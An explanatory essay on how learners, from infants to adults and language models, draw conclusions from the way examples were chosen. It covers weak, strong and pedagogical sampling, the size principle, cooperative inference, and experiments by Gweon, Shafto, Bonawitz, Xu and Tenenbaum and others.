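# Inferring the teacher's intent from examples: how learners, including language models, use the fact that examples were chosen

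## What a learner can conclude from the way examples were chosen

Inductive learning is inferring a general rule that covers new cases from particular examples. A learner can use both the examples and what it knows about how they were selected. A teacher picks examples to convey a rule, so the same examples can carry more information when they come from a teacher than when they come from someone who picked whatever was nearest. The learner's belief about how the examples were selected is its *sampling assumption*. Cognitive scientists developed the theory of sampling assumptions to explain how children and adults learn so much from so little. The theory is now also relevant to language models, which learn tasks from examples that people give them.

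*Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010) reports a simple demonstration of the effect in children of about 15 months. An experimenter showed each child a clear-fronted box holding twelve yellow balls and four blue ones. The experimenter reached in, took out three blue balls one after another, squeezed each so that it squeaked, and then handed the child a yellow ball. Only 33% of the children squeezed the yellow ball, and 38% did when the researchers repeated the condition. With another group, the experimenter turned the box upside down and shook it until three blue balls fell out, and 76% of the children squeezed the yellow ball. The groups were small, at 15 to 17 children each, but the difference was large against both runs of the reaching-in condition.

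All these children learned that three blue balls squeak. That could mean that every ball in the box squeaks or that only the blue ones do. An adult who reaches past a dozen yellow balls to take three blue ones probably chose them for a reason, most obviously because they squeak. If three blue balls tumble out of a shaken box, they were selected by chance, so their colour doesn't indicate which balls squeak.

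### Hypotheses, priors and likelihoods

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much the way examples were chosen should affect what a learner concludes, and a guessing game shows how it works. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, had people imagine a computer program that uses a hidden rule to accept some of the whole numbers up to 100 and reject the others. The player sees a few accepted numbers and judges which others the program would accept. Suppose the player sees 2, 16 and 4, an example that Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) use to explain the game in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*.

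Each candidate rule is a *hypothesis*. "Powers of two" is a hypothesis that fits these numbers, and so are "even numbers" and "any number at all". Before seeing any examples the player already finds some hypotheses more believable than others, and the probability that the player gives a hypothesis at that stage is its *prior*. The *likelihood* is the probability of getting exactly these examples if the hypothesis is true. People often confuse it with the probability that the hypothesis is true, given the examples. That second quantity is the one the player is after, and its name is the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them:

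P(h | d) = [ P(d | h) × P(h) ] ÷ [ sum over all hypotheses h′ of P(d | h′) × P(h′) ]

Here h is a hypothesis, d is the set of examples (the "data"), and the vertical bar means "given". The first bracket is the likelihood times the prior. The second is the sum of that product over every hypothesis under consideration, which makes the posteriors sum to one. When a learner compares two hypotheses, the second bracket cancels, so the learner can multiply the starting odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods. A player who starts out thinking two rules are equally believable, then sees examples that are twice as probable under one of them, should favour that rule by two to one.

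The prior captures what the learner knew before seeing the examples. The learner's assumption about how the examples were chosen is part of the likelihood, because the probability of a set of examples depends on the process that produced it.

The learner in Bayes' rule can be a language model, which is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. This training sets the model's weights, a very large set of numbers inside the program. A user then gives the model a text to respond to, called the prompt. The prompt may contain demonstrations, which are examples of a task, usually an input paired with a response. If the demonstrations are English words, each followed by its opposite, and a new word comes next, a capable model will usually supply that word's opposite, although nobody has stated the task. Adopting a task or rule from examples in the prompt,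 with no change to the weights, is called *in-context learning*. In further training, a developer instead uses examples to adjust the weights. The right conclusion to draw from demonstrations can depend on how they got into the prompt. A user with a task in mind may have written them, a search program may have fetched them because they resembled the question, or an attacker may have planted them.

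### Weak, strong and pedagogical sampling

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, distinguish three sampling assumptions, each giving a different likelihood. They illustrate the two simpler ones with a speaker who has the concept "cat" in mind, in a room with n objects.

Under *weak sampling*, the speaker picks an object in the room at random and then labels it. The speaker may, for example, pick a desk and say that it is not a cat. Each of the n objects has the same 1/n chance of being picked, whatever the concept is. An example therefore rules out the concepts it contradicts and does not change the relative probabilities of the rest.

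Under *strong sampling*, the speaker picks at random from the cats alone. If there are |h| cats in the room, each has a 1/|h| chance of being picked. The concept now affects the choice, and the fewer members it has, the more likely each one is to be picked.

In *pedagogical sampling*, a teacher who knows the concept chooses examples to lead the learner to it. A teacher trying to explain "cat" will pass over a nearby hairless cat, although it is as much a cat as any other. The probability that the teacher chooses a given example depends on the rival concepts as well as the true one, because a good example rules out the rivals. Calculating that probability requires a model of what the learner will infer from each example, which in turn depends on what the learner believes about the teacher.

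### The number game worked through

Suppose a learner gives "powers of two" and "even numbers" equal priors. Up to 100, there are seven powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and fifty even numbers.

Under weak sampling, the chance of picking 2, then 16, then 4 from a hundred numbers is (1/100)³. Both rules accept all three, so the likelihoods are the same and the odds stay at one to one. Seeing more powers of two doesn't change the odds, as long as they are all even.

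Under strong sampling, the three numbers come from those that fit the rule. Their probability is (1/7)³, or 1 in 343, if the rule is "powers of two", and (1/50)³, or 1 in 125,000, if it is "even numbers". Dividing the larger by the smaller gives (50/7)³, which is about 364 to 1 in favour of "powers of two". The number 2 alone would have given about 7 to 1, and 2 and 16 together about 51 to 1. (The sum assumes that the program may repeat itself. If it never shows the same number twice, the final figure is 560 to 1.)

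Under strong sampling, a rule that covers fewer cases gains support relative to broader rules with each example that fits it, and these gains multiply. This is called the *size principle*. For example, three powers of two in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the program accepted every even number, because it could also have produced numbers like 38 or 94.

If these are the only two possible rules, the player's probability that the program accepts 12 equals the probability that the rule is "even numbers", which is one half under weak sampling and about 0.3% under strong sampling. The number 1 is a power of two but is odd, so the probability that the program accepts it is one half under weak sampling and about 99.7% under strong sampling.

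On its own, the size principle would mislead a learner. "Powers of two except 32" fits the examples and covers only six numbers, so its likelihood is (7/6)³, or about 1.6, times that of "powers of two". The likelihood of "the numbers 2, 4 and 16 and nothing else" is nearly 13 times that of "powers of two". Players ignore such rules because they find them absurd from the start, which in Bayes' rule means giving them tiny priors. Any claim that a learner "should" prefer the narrow rule depends on a view of which rules were serious candidates before the examples were seen.

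Tenenbaum tested whether eight people reason this way. They knew that the examples were drawn at random from the numbers the rule accepted, so strong sampling was the correct assumption. After the single example 16, they gave most test numbers fairly similar ratings. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near 1 and other numbers near 0. A Bayesian model that included the size principle accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. A version whose likelihood depended only on whether a rule fit the examples, as under weak sampling, accounted for 74%. A model that always chose the narrowest rule did worst, at 47%, because its predictions after one example were far too confident.

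Eight people is a small sample, and other work suggests that learners vary a good deal. *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, by Navarro, Dry and Lee, treats weak and strong sampling as the two ends of a scale. Its learner assumes that each example has a probability θ of being drawn from the rule's own members, and otherwise carries no information about the rule's size. In the number game, each fitting example then has a likelihood of (1 − θ)/100 + θ/|h|. Across two experiments with simpler, one-dimensional problems, most people's judgements matched such a mixture, though θ varied widely between people. Even a low θ can clearly favour the smaller rule. The numbers 2, 16 and 4 favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 132 to 1 at θ = 0.5, and by about 9 to 1 at θ = 0.1.

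The same arithmetic applies to the infants' box. "Only blue balls squeak" covers four balls, and "all balls squeak" covers sixteen. If the experimenter picked the three blue balls at random from the squeaky ones, the sample favors the narrow rule by (16/4)³, or 64 to 1. If the balls fell out by chance, it favors neither rule. Gweon and colleagues also tried a box with twelve blue balls and four yellow ones. There the sample favors the narrow rule by only (16/12)³, a little over 2 to 1, and 80% of the infants squeezed the yellow ball, even though the experimenter had again reached in for three blue ones.

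### Fit, selection and the represented teacher

Discussions of this subject tend to confuse three claims about learners that need different evidence. The weakest is that a learner's conclusions *fit* the examples. A stronger claim is that the conclusions change with how someone *selected* the examples. The strongest is that the learner *represents a teacher*, meaning that its conclusion depends on some internal stand-in for a person with a goal.

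A learner shows fit if its answers on new cases follow a rule that the examples obey. For example, a player who sees 2, 16 and 4 shows fit by accepting 32 and rejecting 12. The player might do this only because they prefer powers of two, without considering sampling at all, since a prior of 364 to 1 under weak sampling produces the same answers as equal priors under strong sampling. If the preference for the narrow rule sharpens as examples accumulate, that is stronger evidence that the learner considers how the examples were chosen, because a fixed prior under weak sampling would not produce this sharpening. But a learner could show the same sharpening in every situation, including those where the examples arrived by accident.

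Testing whether selection matters therefore requires comparing cases where the examples are the same and only the account of how they were chosen changes. One such comparison is between reaching into the box and shaking it. Another is a word-learning experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum, which Lewis and Frank repeated five times in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*. The learner sees three objects of one narrow kind, all labelled with the same new word. Either a teacher pointed out the second and third objects, or the learner found them by guessing. Across the five repetitions combined, people interpreted the word more narrowly when the teacher chose the objects, although the effect was smaller than in the original experiment.

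A result like that does not yet show that the learner represents a teacher, because strong sampling involves no teaching, only random draws from the examples that fit the rule. Gweon and colleagues acknowledge that strong and pedagogical sampling make qualitatively the same predictions for the infants in their study.

*The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) shows how easily the two assumptions get mixed up. Its calculation for strong sampling uses random draws from the animals that have some biological property, but its instructions for the "strong sampling" group describe someone who deliberately chose the animals to illustrate the variety of living things with the property, as a teacher would. People in this group were more reluctant to extend the property to a whole class, such as mammals, than people who read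 that a student had opened a book at random pages. (The groups also answered different filler questions, designed to reinforce each story.) The account of how the animals were selected therefore affected people's conclusions, but the experiment cannot settle whether they had in mind random draws from a list or a person trying to help them.

A test of whether learners represent the teacher needs a case where a teacher's choice and a random draw from the examples that fit the rule would lead to different conclusions. Suppose there are three cards, 4, 6 and 9, and the learner knows that the rule is "even", "square" or "multiple of six". The learner sees the 4. "Even" and "square" each cover two cards, so the 4 favors neither of them under strong or weak sampling. Now suppose a teacher chose the card. If the rule were "square", the teacher could have shown the 9, which fits no other rule. If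 the rule were "even", the only alternative was the 6, which would have suggested "multiple of six". The 4 is therefore some evidence for "even". If learners favor "even" when they believe a teacher chose the card, but not when they believe a machine drew it at random from the cards that fit the rule, the size principle cannot explain the preference.

What a learner can conclude also depends on the goal of the person choosing. *Learning from others*, by Shafto, Goodman and Frank, describes a box with two buttons and a light. Bob presses both buttons at once and the light comes on. If Bob pressed at random, three explanations have a probability of one third each: the first button works the light, the second does, or it takes both. If Bob knows how the box works and simply wants the light on, the probability that it takes both rises to one half, because if one button were enough he could have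 pressed just that one. If Bob wants to show an onlooker how the box works, the probability rises further, because pressing both buttons would be a confusing demonstration if only one were needed. Bob's knowledge and action are the same in the last two cases, so a learner who draws different conclusions from them is responding to his goal.

Such behaviour would not show how the learner reaches its conclusion. Shafto and colleagues stress that people could arrive at the answers of their 2014 model without explicit reasoning of the form "the teacher thinks that I think", and Navarro and colleagues note that Bayesian models tend not to specify the psychological process. A learner with long experience of being taught might just have a habit of reading deliberately chosen examples narrowly. Researchers can distinguish such a habit from a representation of the teacher by testing a situation that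 the habit does not cover, such as a teacher who knows only half the rule, or one who wants the learner to get it wrong. With a language model, they can also look for an internal state that tracks the teacher's goal, alter it, and see whether the model's conclusion changes.

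## How a teacher and a learner reason about each other

Under pedagogical sampling, the teacher's choice and the learner's conclusion depend on each other. Shafto and colleagues express this as two equations, one for each party. The teacher's equation is:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) is the probability the learner will give to rule h after seeing examples d. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To use the equation, we fix the rule the teacher has in mind, compute the right-hand side for every set of examples the teacher could show, and scale the results so that they add up to one.

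The exponent α (alpha) controls how strongly the teacher favours the most effective examples. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit the rule. At α = 1, if one example would leave the learner twice as confident in the rule as another, the teacher is twice as likely to pick it. As α grows without limit, the teacher always picks the best example, which relies on knowing exactly what the learner already believes. Shafto and colleagues preferred to let the teacher sometimes pick less effective examples, and set α to 1 in all their experiments.

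The learner's equation is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choice as the likelihood:

P_learner(h | d) = [ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) ] ÷ [ sum over all hypotheses h′ of P_teacher(d | h′) × P(h′) ]

Each equation depends on the answer to the other. One way to solve them is fixed-point iteration, which starts with a guess and improves it. We first assume that the teacher picks examples at random. We then work out what a learner would conclude from each example, what a teacher who anticipates those conclusions would show, what a learner who anticipates that teacher would conclude, and so on until the numbers stop changing.

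### Two rules and two items

Suppose rule A covers only item a, while rule B covers both a and b. The learner considers the rules equally likely before seeing item a.

A *literal learner* treats examples as produced by the rule rather than chosen to teach it. Under strong sampling, rule A always produces example a, and rule B produces it half of the time. The size principle therefore gives odds of two to one for A, so the literal learner believes A with probability 2/3.

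Now take a teacher of B who anticipates a literal learner, with α = 1. Showing a would leave the learner believing B at 1/3. Showing b would make the learner certain of B, because A does not cover b. The teacher's choices are therefore in the ratio 1/3 to 1, which means showing a 1/4 of the time and b 3/4 of the time. A teacher of A can only show a. A *pedagogic learner*, who assumes that someone chose the examples to teach, compares a probability of 1 under A with 1/4 under B, and believes A at 4/5. A teacher of B who anticipates this learner shows a even less often, and so on:

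| Rounds of anticipation | How often a teacher of B shows a | Belief in A after seeing a |
|---|---|---|
| None (literal learner) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| One | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| Two | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| Three | 1/8 | 8/9 |

The learner sees the same item in every row, but the absence of b becomes stronger evidence against B with each row. A literal learner can infer little from that absence, because a random draw from B misses b half of the time. A helpful teacher of B would rarely omit b, because b would identify B, so a learner who assumes the teacher is helpful can infer more from its absence.

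A higher α speeds this up. At α = 2, a teacher of B who anticipates a literal learner shows example a only 1/10 of the time, and the pedagogic learner's belief in A reaches 10/11 after one round. At α = 1, reaching 10/11 takes four rounds.

The same method applies to the three cards in the previous section, where a learner sees a 4 and the candidate rules are "even", "square" and "multiple of six". With equal priors, a literal learner assigns "even" and "square" a probability of 1/2 each. One round of anticipation at α = 1 raises "even" to 9/14, or about 64%, and a second round raises it to about 72%.

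### Where the iteration ends

The calculation works on a table with a row for each example and a column for each rule. With equal priors and α = 1, the teacher's step rescales every column to add up to one, and the learner's step does the same to every row. In *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) recognised this as Sinkhorn scaling, which mathematicians had studied since the 1960s. They call the theory *cooperative inference* and measure its success by the average probability that the learner arrives at the rule the teacher meant.

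For tables with as many examples as rules, they proved that communication becomes perfect in the limit exactly when there is only one way to give every rule its own example. In the two-rule case, only a fits A, which leaves b for B. The three cards also meet this condition, because only the 6 fits "multiple of six", which leaves the 4 for "even" and the 9 for "square".

Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, proved that the iteration converges for any finite table in which every example fits some rule and every rule has some example. However, convergence does not guarantee that the learner will identify the right rule. For example, if two rules both cover items x and y and nothing else, a teacher could show x for one rule and y for the other, or the reverse. A learner who knew the convention would always identify the right rule. But a pair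 who start from random choice have no reason to adopt either convention, and the iteration leaves their choices random. The equations can have several solutions, and the starting guess determines which one the iteration finds.

Convergence can also be slow. In the two-rule example, the odds on A start at 2 to 1 and rise by 2 with each round of anticipation, so it takes 49 rounds for the probability of A to reach 99%.

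The certainty in that example also depends on the equal priors. Suppose the learner starts out thinking B is four times as probable as A. A literal learner who sees a then believes A at 1/3, and iterating at α = 1 raises this to a limit of only 2/5. The teacher of B knows that the learner already favours B and so has less need to show b, which makes the omission of b much weaker evidence for A.

So far the teacher and the learner have agreed on the priors and on which examples fit which rules, but real people agree only roughly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, proved that small enough disagreements change the solution only slightly. They also found that a high α magnifies disagreements. A teacher who always picks the single best example may pick one that a learner with slightly different beliefs misinterprets. This supports using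 a softer rule for choosing examples.

### The same reasoning in conversation

Listeners use omissions in the same way. If someone looks at three apples and says that some of them are red, most listeners conclude that not all of them are. "Some" would be literally true if all three were red, but a helpful speaker would then have said "all". "Some" corresponds to item a, which fits both possibilities, and "all" corresponds to b.

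Linguists and psychologists model this with the Rational Speech Act framework. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes a literal listener who takes words at face value, a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind, and a further listener who reasons about the speaker. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto trace the framework back to earlier models of teaching. The main mathematical difference is that Rational Speech Act models usually stop after one or two steps, while Shafto and colleagues iterate until the answer stops changing. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared both versions with bets that people in an earlier experiment placed on the number of red apples, and both reproduced the reading of "some" as "not all".

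Teaching and conversation also differ in subject matter. Shafto and colleagues point out that an example carries information by itself, whereas a word depends on a convention. Speakers in these models usually convey a particular fact, while teachers convey a general rule. Someone who is good at working out what a speaker meant by "some" may therefore not be as good at inferring a rule from chosen examples.

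### Three experiments with teachers and learners

Shafto and colleagues tested their model with "teaching games", in which people either chose examples to teach a concept or drew conclusions from examples. No participant had a live partner, and the experimenters told learners where the examples had come from.

In the game for rule-based concepts, 73 undergraduates worked with rectangles hidden on a board. The 18 who began as teachers saw a rectangle and clicked on two points, and the computer marked each as inside or outside. The model predicts that teachers will put inside points in the corners and outside points just beyond the edge, since these rule out the most alternatives. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were in the band nearest the edge.

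People then drew the rectangle they thought was correct. Those who believed that a teacher had supplied two inside points tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners, while those who had picked their own points did not. This difference is limited evidence for the learner's half of the model, because the two groups also saw different points. Strong sampling also favours a fairly tight rectangle around two inside points.

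The experiment on prototype concepts, which have typical members and no sharp boundary, avoids both problems. The concept was a kind of object containing a line, with most lines close to an average length. Each of 28 teachers chose from 27 of these objects, and nearly half picked one short, one medium and one long line, as the model predicts. Random draws would mostly have produced three medium ones. A separate group of 84 people each saw three lines and rated how likely nine new lines were to belong. Some saw lines that a teacher had chosen, and others saw random ones. Within each of these groups, the experimenters told some people that the lines came from a teacher and others that they were random. People who thought a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths, whichever lines they had seen. Strong sampling makes the same prediction whether people think the lines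 came from a teacher or were random, so it cannot explain the difference.

In the third experiment, on causal concepts, eighty-six undergraduates worked with sets of three variables, where switching one on could switch on others. Teachers had to pick two interventions that would show a learner how the variables were connected. For the three kinds of structure, the correlations between how often the model predicted they would choose each pair and how often they did were between 0.94 and 0.97.

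The evidence learners saw was sometimes ambiguous. Suppose a teacher switches on the same variable twice and all three variables come on both times. That variable might directly cause the other two, or it might cause one of them, which then causes the last. A teacher trying to convey the chain would have done better to switch on the middle variable the second time. As predicted, learners who believed a teacher had chosen the interventions favoured the direct-cause structure in such cases, although among people who had not taught first, the difference from learners with no teacher was only borderline significant (p = 0.054).

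In these games, the model describes teachers well, but it describes learners well mainly when they have just been teachers. People who had played the teacher before learning showed all seven effects the model predicted for learners across the rectangle and causal experiments, while people who had only learned from a teacher showed four. When a pair of points had one inside the rectangle and one outside, this second group showed the opposite of the predicted pattern.

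### What real teachers do that the model does not

These games allow few kinds of example, which makes it easier for a model to predict a teacher's choices. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, gave teachers much more freedom. They asked 40 people recruited from an online marketplace to teach four regular expressions, which are formulas that describe sets of text strings. One matched any string of exactly five digits, and another matched anything ending in "s". The teachers saw the rules in plain English and could write as many strings as they liked, labeling each as matching or not.

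Teachers wrote between one and thirteen strings per rule and mislabelled 6.6% of them. Many of the non-matching strings were near misses, such as "1234" for the five-digit rule. Teachers also tended to write strings in clusters, for example by writing "12345" as a match and then editing it slightly to make a non-match. Ouyang and Frank counted an average of 3.27 clusters per lesson, compared with about 5 if the strings had been unrelated. The first string in a cluster was a match 102 times and a non-match 28 times. A learner who treated the strings as independent draws would therefore lose the information in their order and similarity.

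Ouyang and Frank then compared two computer learners on these lessons. The literal learner assumed weak sampling, and the pedagogic learner assumed a teacher who favoured short, informative lessons. Each had to choose between the correct expression and two similar ones. In one of the most favourable settings, the pedagogic learner gave the correct expression a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.25 for the literal learner, but at α = 1 the two did equally well. Ouyang and Frank suggest that human teachers may be more selective than α = 1 implies. Their pedagogic learner did not account for clusters or order, so the experiment shows the value of expecting a helpful teacher but not how much a learner could gain from a more realistic model of one. They also suspect that mislabelled examples would be especially harmful to a learner that expects help.

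Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, found another habit of human teachers. They asked 151 people to teach sets of three short bead patterns, or motifs, using a single necklace of ten beads in two colours. If the colours are written as 0 and 1 and the motifs are 000, 11 and 001, both 0000000111 and 0001100011 contain all three. A learner could mistake the first necklace for an example of 13 other sets, and the second for an example of 46, so the model ranks the first higher.

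That necklace is also simpler, meaning that a shorter description is enough to reproduce it. The model has no built-in preference for simplicity, but it tends to choose simpler necklaces than random selection would, because simpler necklaces usually have fewer wrong interpretations. People's choices fit this model better than they fit strong sampling, but people chose even simpler necklaces than the model did. For the motifs 00, 100 and 101, people tended to make 0010010100, where the motifs appear one after another from the left. The model preferred 1000000101, where an extra 00 in the middle prevents a learner from reading off the three motifs one after another. Adding a preference for left-to-right order improved the model's fit, but neither that preference nor a preference for simplicity fit people's choices as well without the reasoning about learners.

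In a second experiment, 295 learners tried to work out the motifs without knowing who or what had made each necklace. They identified more motifs from human necklaces than from the model's, and more from the model's than from random ones. When they had to make new necklaces, the human examples helped, but the model's had no clear advantage over random ones.

This is good evidence about teachers, but it doesn't show that learners were reasoning about a teacher. A well-chosen example has fewer wrong readings, so it can help a literal learner too. On average, the learners recovered about one motif out of three, slightly fewer than a computer learner that assumed strong sampling. In 30% of trials they reported motifs inconsistent with the necklace they saw.

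### Is the recursion too costly?

An obvious objection to the model is that nobody could do the calculation in their head. Shafto and colleagues reduced the board in the rectangle game to a six-by-six grid, but that still leaves 196 rectangles and 5,040 labelled pairs of points, so each round of the iteration rescales a table of nearly a million entries. They accept that the reasoning would be "extremely demanding" if people carried it out literally, and more so with each extra level.

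Their main reply is that people could reach the model's answers by some process other than recursive reasoning. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* makes the same argument about conversation. This is a fair defence of the model, but it means that a good fit to people's answers is not evidence that they reason recursively.

Another reply is that a little recursion may be enough. People rarely go beyond one or two levels in signalling games, according to work cited in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Structured Signaling Games* (2023). In that paper's own simulations of colour naming, a single round produced a large improvement. In the two-rule example, one round raises the learner's confidence from 2/3 to 4/5, which is two fifths of the way to certainty. But in simulations by Wang, Wang and colleagues, pairs who stopped after one step communicated less well than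 pairs who iterated fully, especially when their beliefs about the examples differed.

It is also hard to tell from behaviour how many rounds of reasoning someone has used. A learner who gives A a probability of 10/11 might have anticipated a teacher with α = 2 once, or a teacher with α = 1 four times. Fitting α to people's answers can therefore make shallow reasoning look deep, or deep reasoning look shallow, unless the experiment also includes problems where the two explanations predict different answers.

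People may also avoid recursion by using what they know about a shared task. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) simulates partners who plan a physical task jointly. Working out which partner should do what often resolves an ambiguous message without deep reasoning about beliefs.

Finally, learners might remember what teachers do instead of working it out each time. Shafto and colleagues propose this to explain why people's learning matched the model's predictions more closely after they had taught. People who had chosen corner points themselves could recognise a corner point as a teacher's choice without reasoning recursively. The experimenters randomly assigned people to teach first, so teaching probably did cause the improvement. But it may have done so by making people take the game more seriously, and the experiments do not distinguish this explanation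 from memory. If memory is the explanation, learners should benefit most in subjects they have taught before and less in unfamiliar ones.

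## What children and adults learn from a teacher's examples

If a helpful teacher shows one thing and stops, a learner can take that as evidence that there is nothing more to show. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) tested whether preschool children draw this conclusion. The experiment used a toy made of coloured pipes with four hidden functions: a yellow tube squeaked when pulled out of a purple one, a button inside a blue tube lit up the tube's other end, a small pad played musical notes, and two black tubes held mirrors that showed children a reversed image of their face.

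### One function out of four

Eighty-five children aged four to six took part at a science museum. The experimenter told 25 of them that she would show how her toy worked, made it squeak, said "This is how my toy works!" and did it again. The other children were split into three groups of 20. In the interrupted condition, she gave the same lesson but broke off right after it, saying that she had forgotten to write something down. In the naive condition, she said she had just found the toy, made it squeak as if by accident, and then repeated the action. In the baseline condition, she only held the toy up and looked at it. She then invited every child to play and work out what the toy did.

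| Average per child | Taught | Interrupted | Naive | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent playing (seconds) | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |
| Different kinds of action tried | 4.00 | 5.30 | 5.90 | 6.15 |
| Share of playing time spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

The taught children explored least on every measure. They tried fewer actions even in the first minute (3.16, against 3.75 to 4.90 in the other groups), so stopping sooner does not fully explain why they tried fewer overall. The statistical tests compared them with the other groups combined, so the tests do not show that they differed from each group individually. The naive group's playing time, for instance, was close to the taught group's.

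The model of teaching predicts this result. Suppose a child has seen the squeaker work and thinks the toy is equally likely to have a working light or not. If someone trying parts at random happened to reach only the squeaker, the probability that it is the only function stays at 1/2. But a teacher who knew about a working light would do better to show both functions, so showing only the squeaker is evidence against a light. With α = 1, the teacher's and learner's equations give a probability of 3/4 that there is only a squeaker after one round of anticipation, 5/6 after two and 7/8 after three. An interruption removes this evidence because the teacher might have been about to show the light, which makes seeing only the squeaker equally probable with or without one.

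Omissions can be informative without a teacher. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, point out that if a learner takes the sentences they hear as a random sample of grammatical ones, a construction that never turns up is probably ungrammatical. Likewise, if the experimenter had picked one of the toy's working functions at random, she would have been four times as likely to pick the squeaker if it were the only function than if there were four. This ratio is the same whether or not she then broke off, so strong sampling predicts equally narrow exploration in the taught and interrupted conditions. The children in the interrupted condition explored more, which suggests that children considered what the teacher would have gone on to show, although the interruption may also have distracted them from the squeaker.

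### Lessons meant for someone else

A good teacher chooses examples to suit a particular learner, so a child who overhears a lesson should draw the same conclusions as the intended learner only if the two know about the same amount. A second experiment tested this prediction with 64 children. One group received the lesson directly. Two groups watched from about two metres away, one while the experimenter taught another child and the other while she taught the watching child's parent. A fourth group heard her say to herself that she liked making the toy squeak, and watched her do it.

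Children who had received the lesson tried 3.13 kinds of action on average, and those who had watched another child receive it tried 3.94. Children tried more if they had watched their parent receive the lesson (5.31) or the experimenter amuse herself (5.13). These last two groups also found more of the other functions, 1.31 and 1.00 on average, compared with 0.50 and 0.75 for the first two. Bonawitz and colleagues concede that an unfamiliar child may have been more interesting to watch than a parent. But children were equally likely to learn about the squeak whether they watched the child's lesson or the parent's, which counts against a difference in attention.

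In both experiments, the inference that made the children efficient learners also misled them, because the experimenter knew about four functions and showed only one. If the experimenter had shown all four, the children would have lost little by not exploring. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that when a teacher knows only part of a subject, letting learners investigate before the lesson may help.

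### Infants and the squeaky balls

Much younger children respond to how an adult picks examples. In experiments by Gweon and colleagues, infants were less likely to squeeze a yellow ball after an adult had taken three blue balls from a mostly yellow box than after three blue balls had fallen out of it. The adult's behaviour didn't show whether she was choosing blue balls or grabbing at random, but the sample suggested she was choosing, because random grabs from that box would seldom produce three blue balls in a row.

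Suppose an infant thinks the balls were equally likely to have been grabbed at random or chosen deliberately from the squeaky ones. The evidence then favours "only blue balls squeak" over "all balls squeak" by 2.5 to 1 after one blue ball, 8.5 to 1 after two and 32.5 to 1 after three. As the number of blue balls rose, the share of infants who squeezed the yellow ball fell from 82% after one to 47% after two, and to 33% and 38% in the two groups that saw three.

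Infants who saw three blue balls also spent longer watching blue balls squeak, which might have taught them to squeeze only blue ones. Another group therefore watched the adult squeeze a single blue ball six times, which matched the number of squeezes and the viewing time. Again, 82% of the infants squeezed the yellow ball.

The model fits these percentages closely, but the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Gweon and colleagues themselves advise caution about one correlation of 0.98 because it rests on five data points. A critique titled *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)* counts more than 7,560 distinct and reasonable Bayesian models that could have been built for the same experiment, so a good fit is little evidence for any one of them. Infants' behaviour differed depending on whether the adult reached into the box or shook it, and that direct comparison holds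 whichever model is right. The data also don't show whether infants work out how the adult is choosing or expect from the start that people choose selectively, because both accounts predict nearly the same behaviour.

### Words from a teacher and words from guessing

In Xu and Tenenbaum's 2007 word-learning experiment, adults and children saw three labelled objects, all of one narrow kind. The second and third came either from a teacher or from the learner's own guesses. Both adults and children were more likely to restrict the word to that kind when the teacher had chosen. Xu and Tenenbaum argued that a Bayesian analysis naturally explains this difference. They argued that models in which learners only associate words with objects do not, because the learner ends up with the same three labelled objects in both conditions.

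The original groups were small, with 14 adults and 24 children. The difference between conditions was 1.49 standard deviations for adults, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 2.97, so the true effect could have been anywhere from almost zero to very large. Lewis and Frank repeated the experiment five times. The difference was always in the same direction but ranged from 0.17 to 0.71, and only the last two results were individually statistically significant. Pooling these with the original results gave 0.53, about a third of the first estimate for adults. The largest repetition, which recruited a preset 500 people, gave 0.71.

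The comparison has a flaw that is hard to avoid. Learners who guessed outside the narrow kind ended up with different examples, so Lewis and Frank had to drop them. In the largest repetition, this removed 63 people, all from the guessing condition. The remaining two groups may therefore have differed in how they approached the task as well as in who chose their examples.

### The number of examples and the order of the trials

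Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) also found that people interpret a new word more narrowly after seeing it applied to three Dalmatians than to one, as the size principle predicts. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) offered a different explanation based on attention and memory. They proposed that when three Dalmatians appear side by side, learners compare them, notice the details they share, and use those details to interpret the word. When Spencer and colleagues showed the pictures one at a time, the effect disappeared and even tended to reverse.

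Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 50 participants each to find out which difference between the two sets of studies mattered. They found that the order of the trials mattered. When people judged single examples first, the effect was large, between 1.10 and 1.43 standard deviations. When they judged sets of three first, it was between −0.43 and 0.02, because they then interpreted the single example narrowly too. Showing the pictures together or one at a time made little difference overall.

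Lewis and Frank think participants who had already seen three Dalmatians treated the next one as a fourth. That would make sense if the participants assumed the same speaker was continuing the same lesson. But the order effect was just as strong when the fourth Dalmatian came with a new word, which should have signalled a new category. Lewis and Frank suggest that participants paid little attention to the words because the task never tested them on the words' meanings, which is plausible but untested. These experiments never varied who chose the examples, so they are evidence about the size principle and not about teaching.

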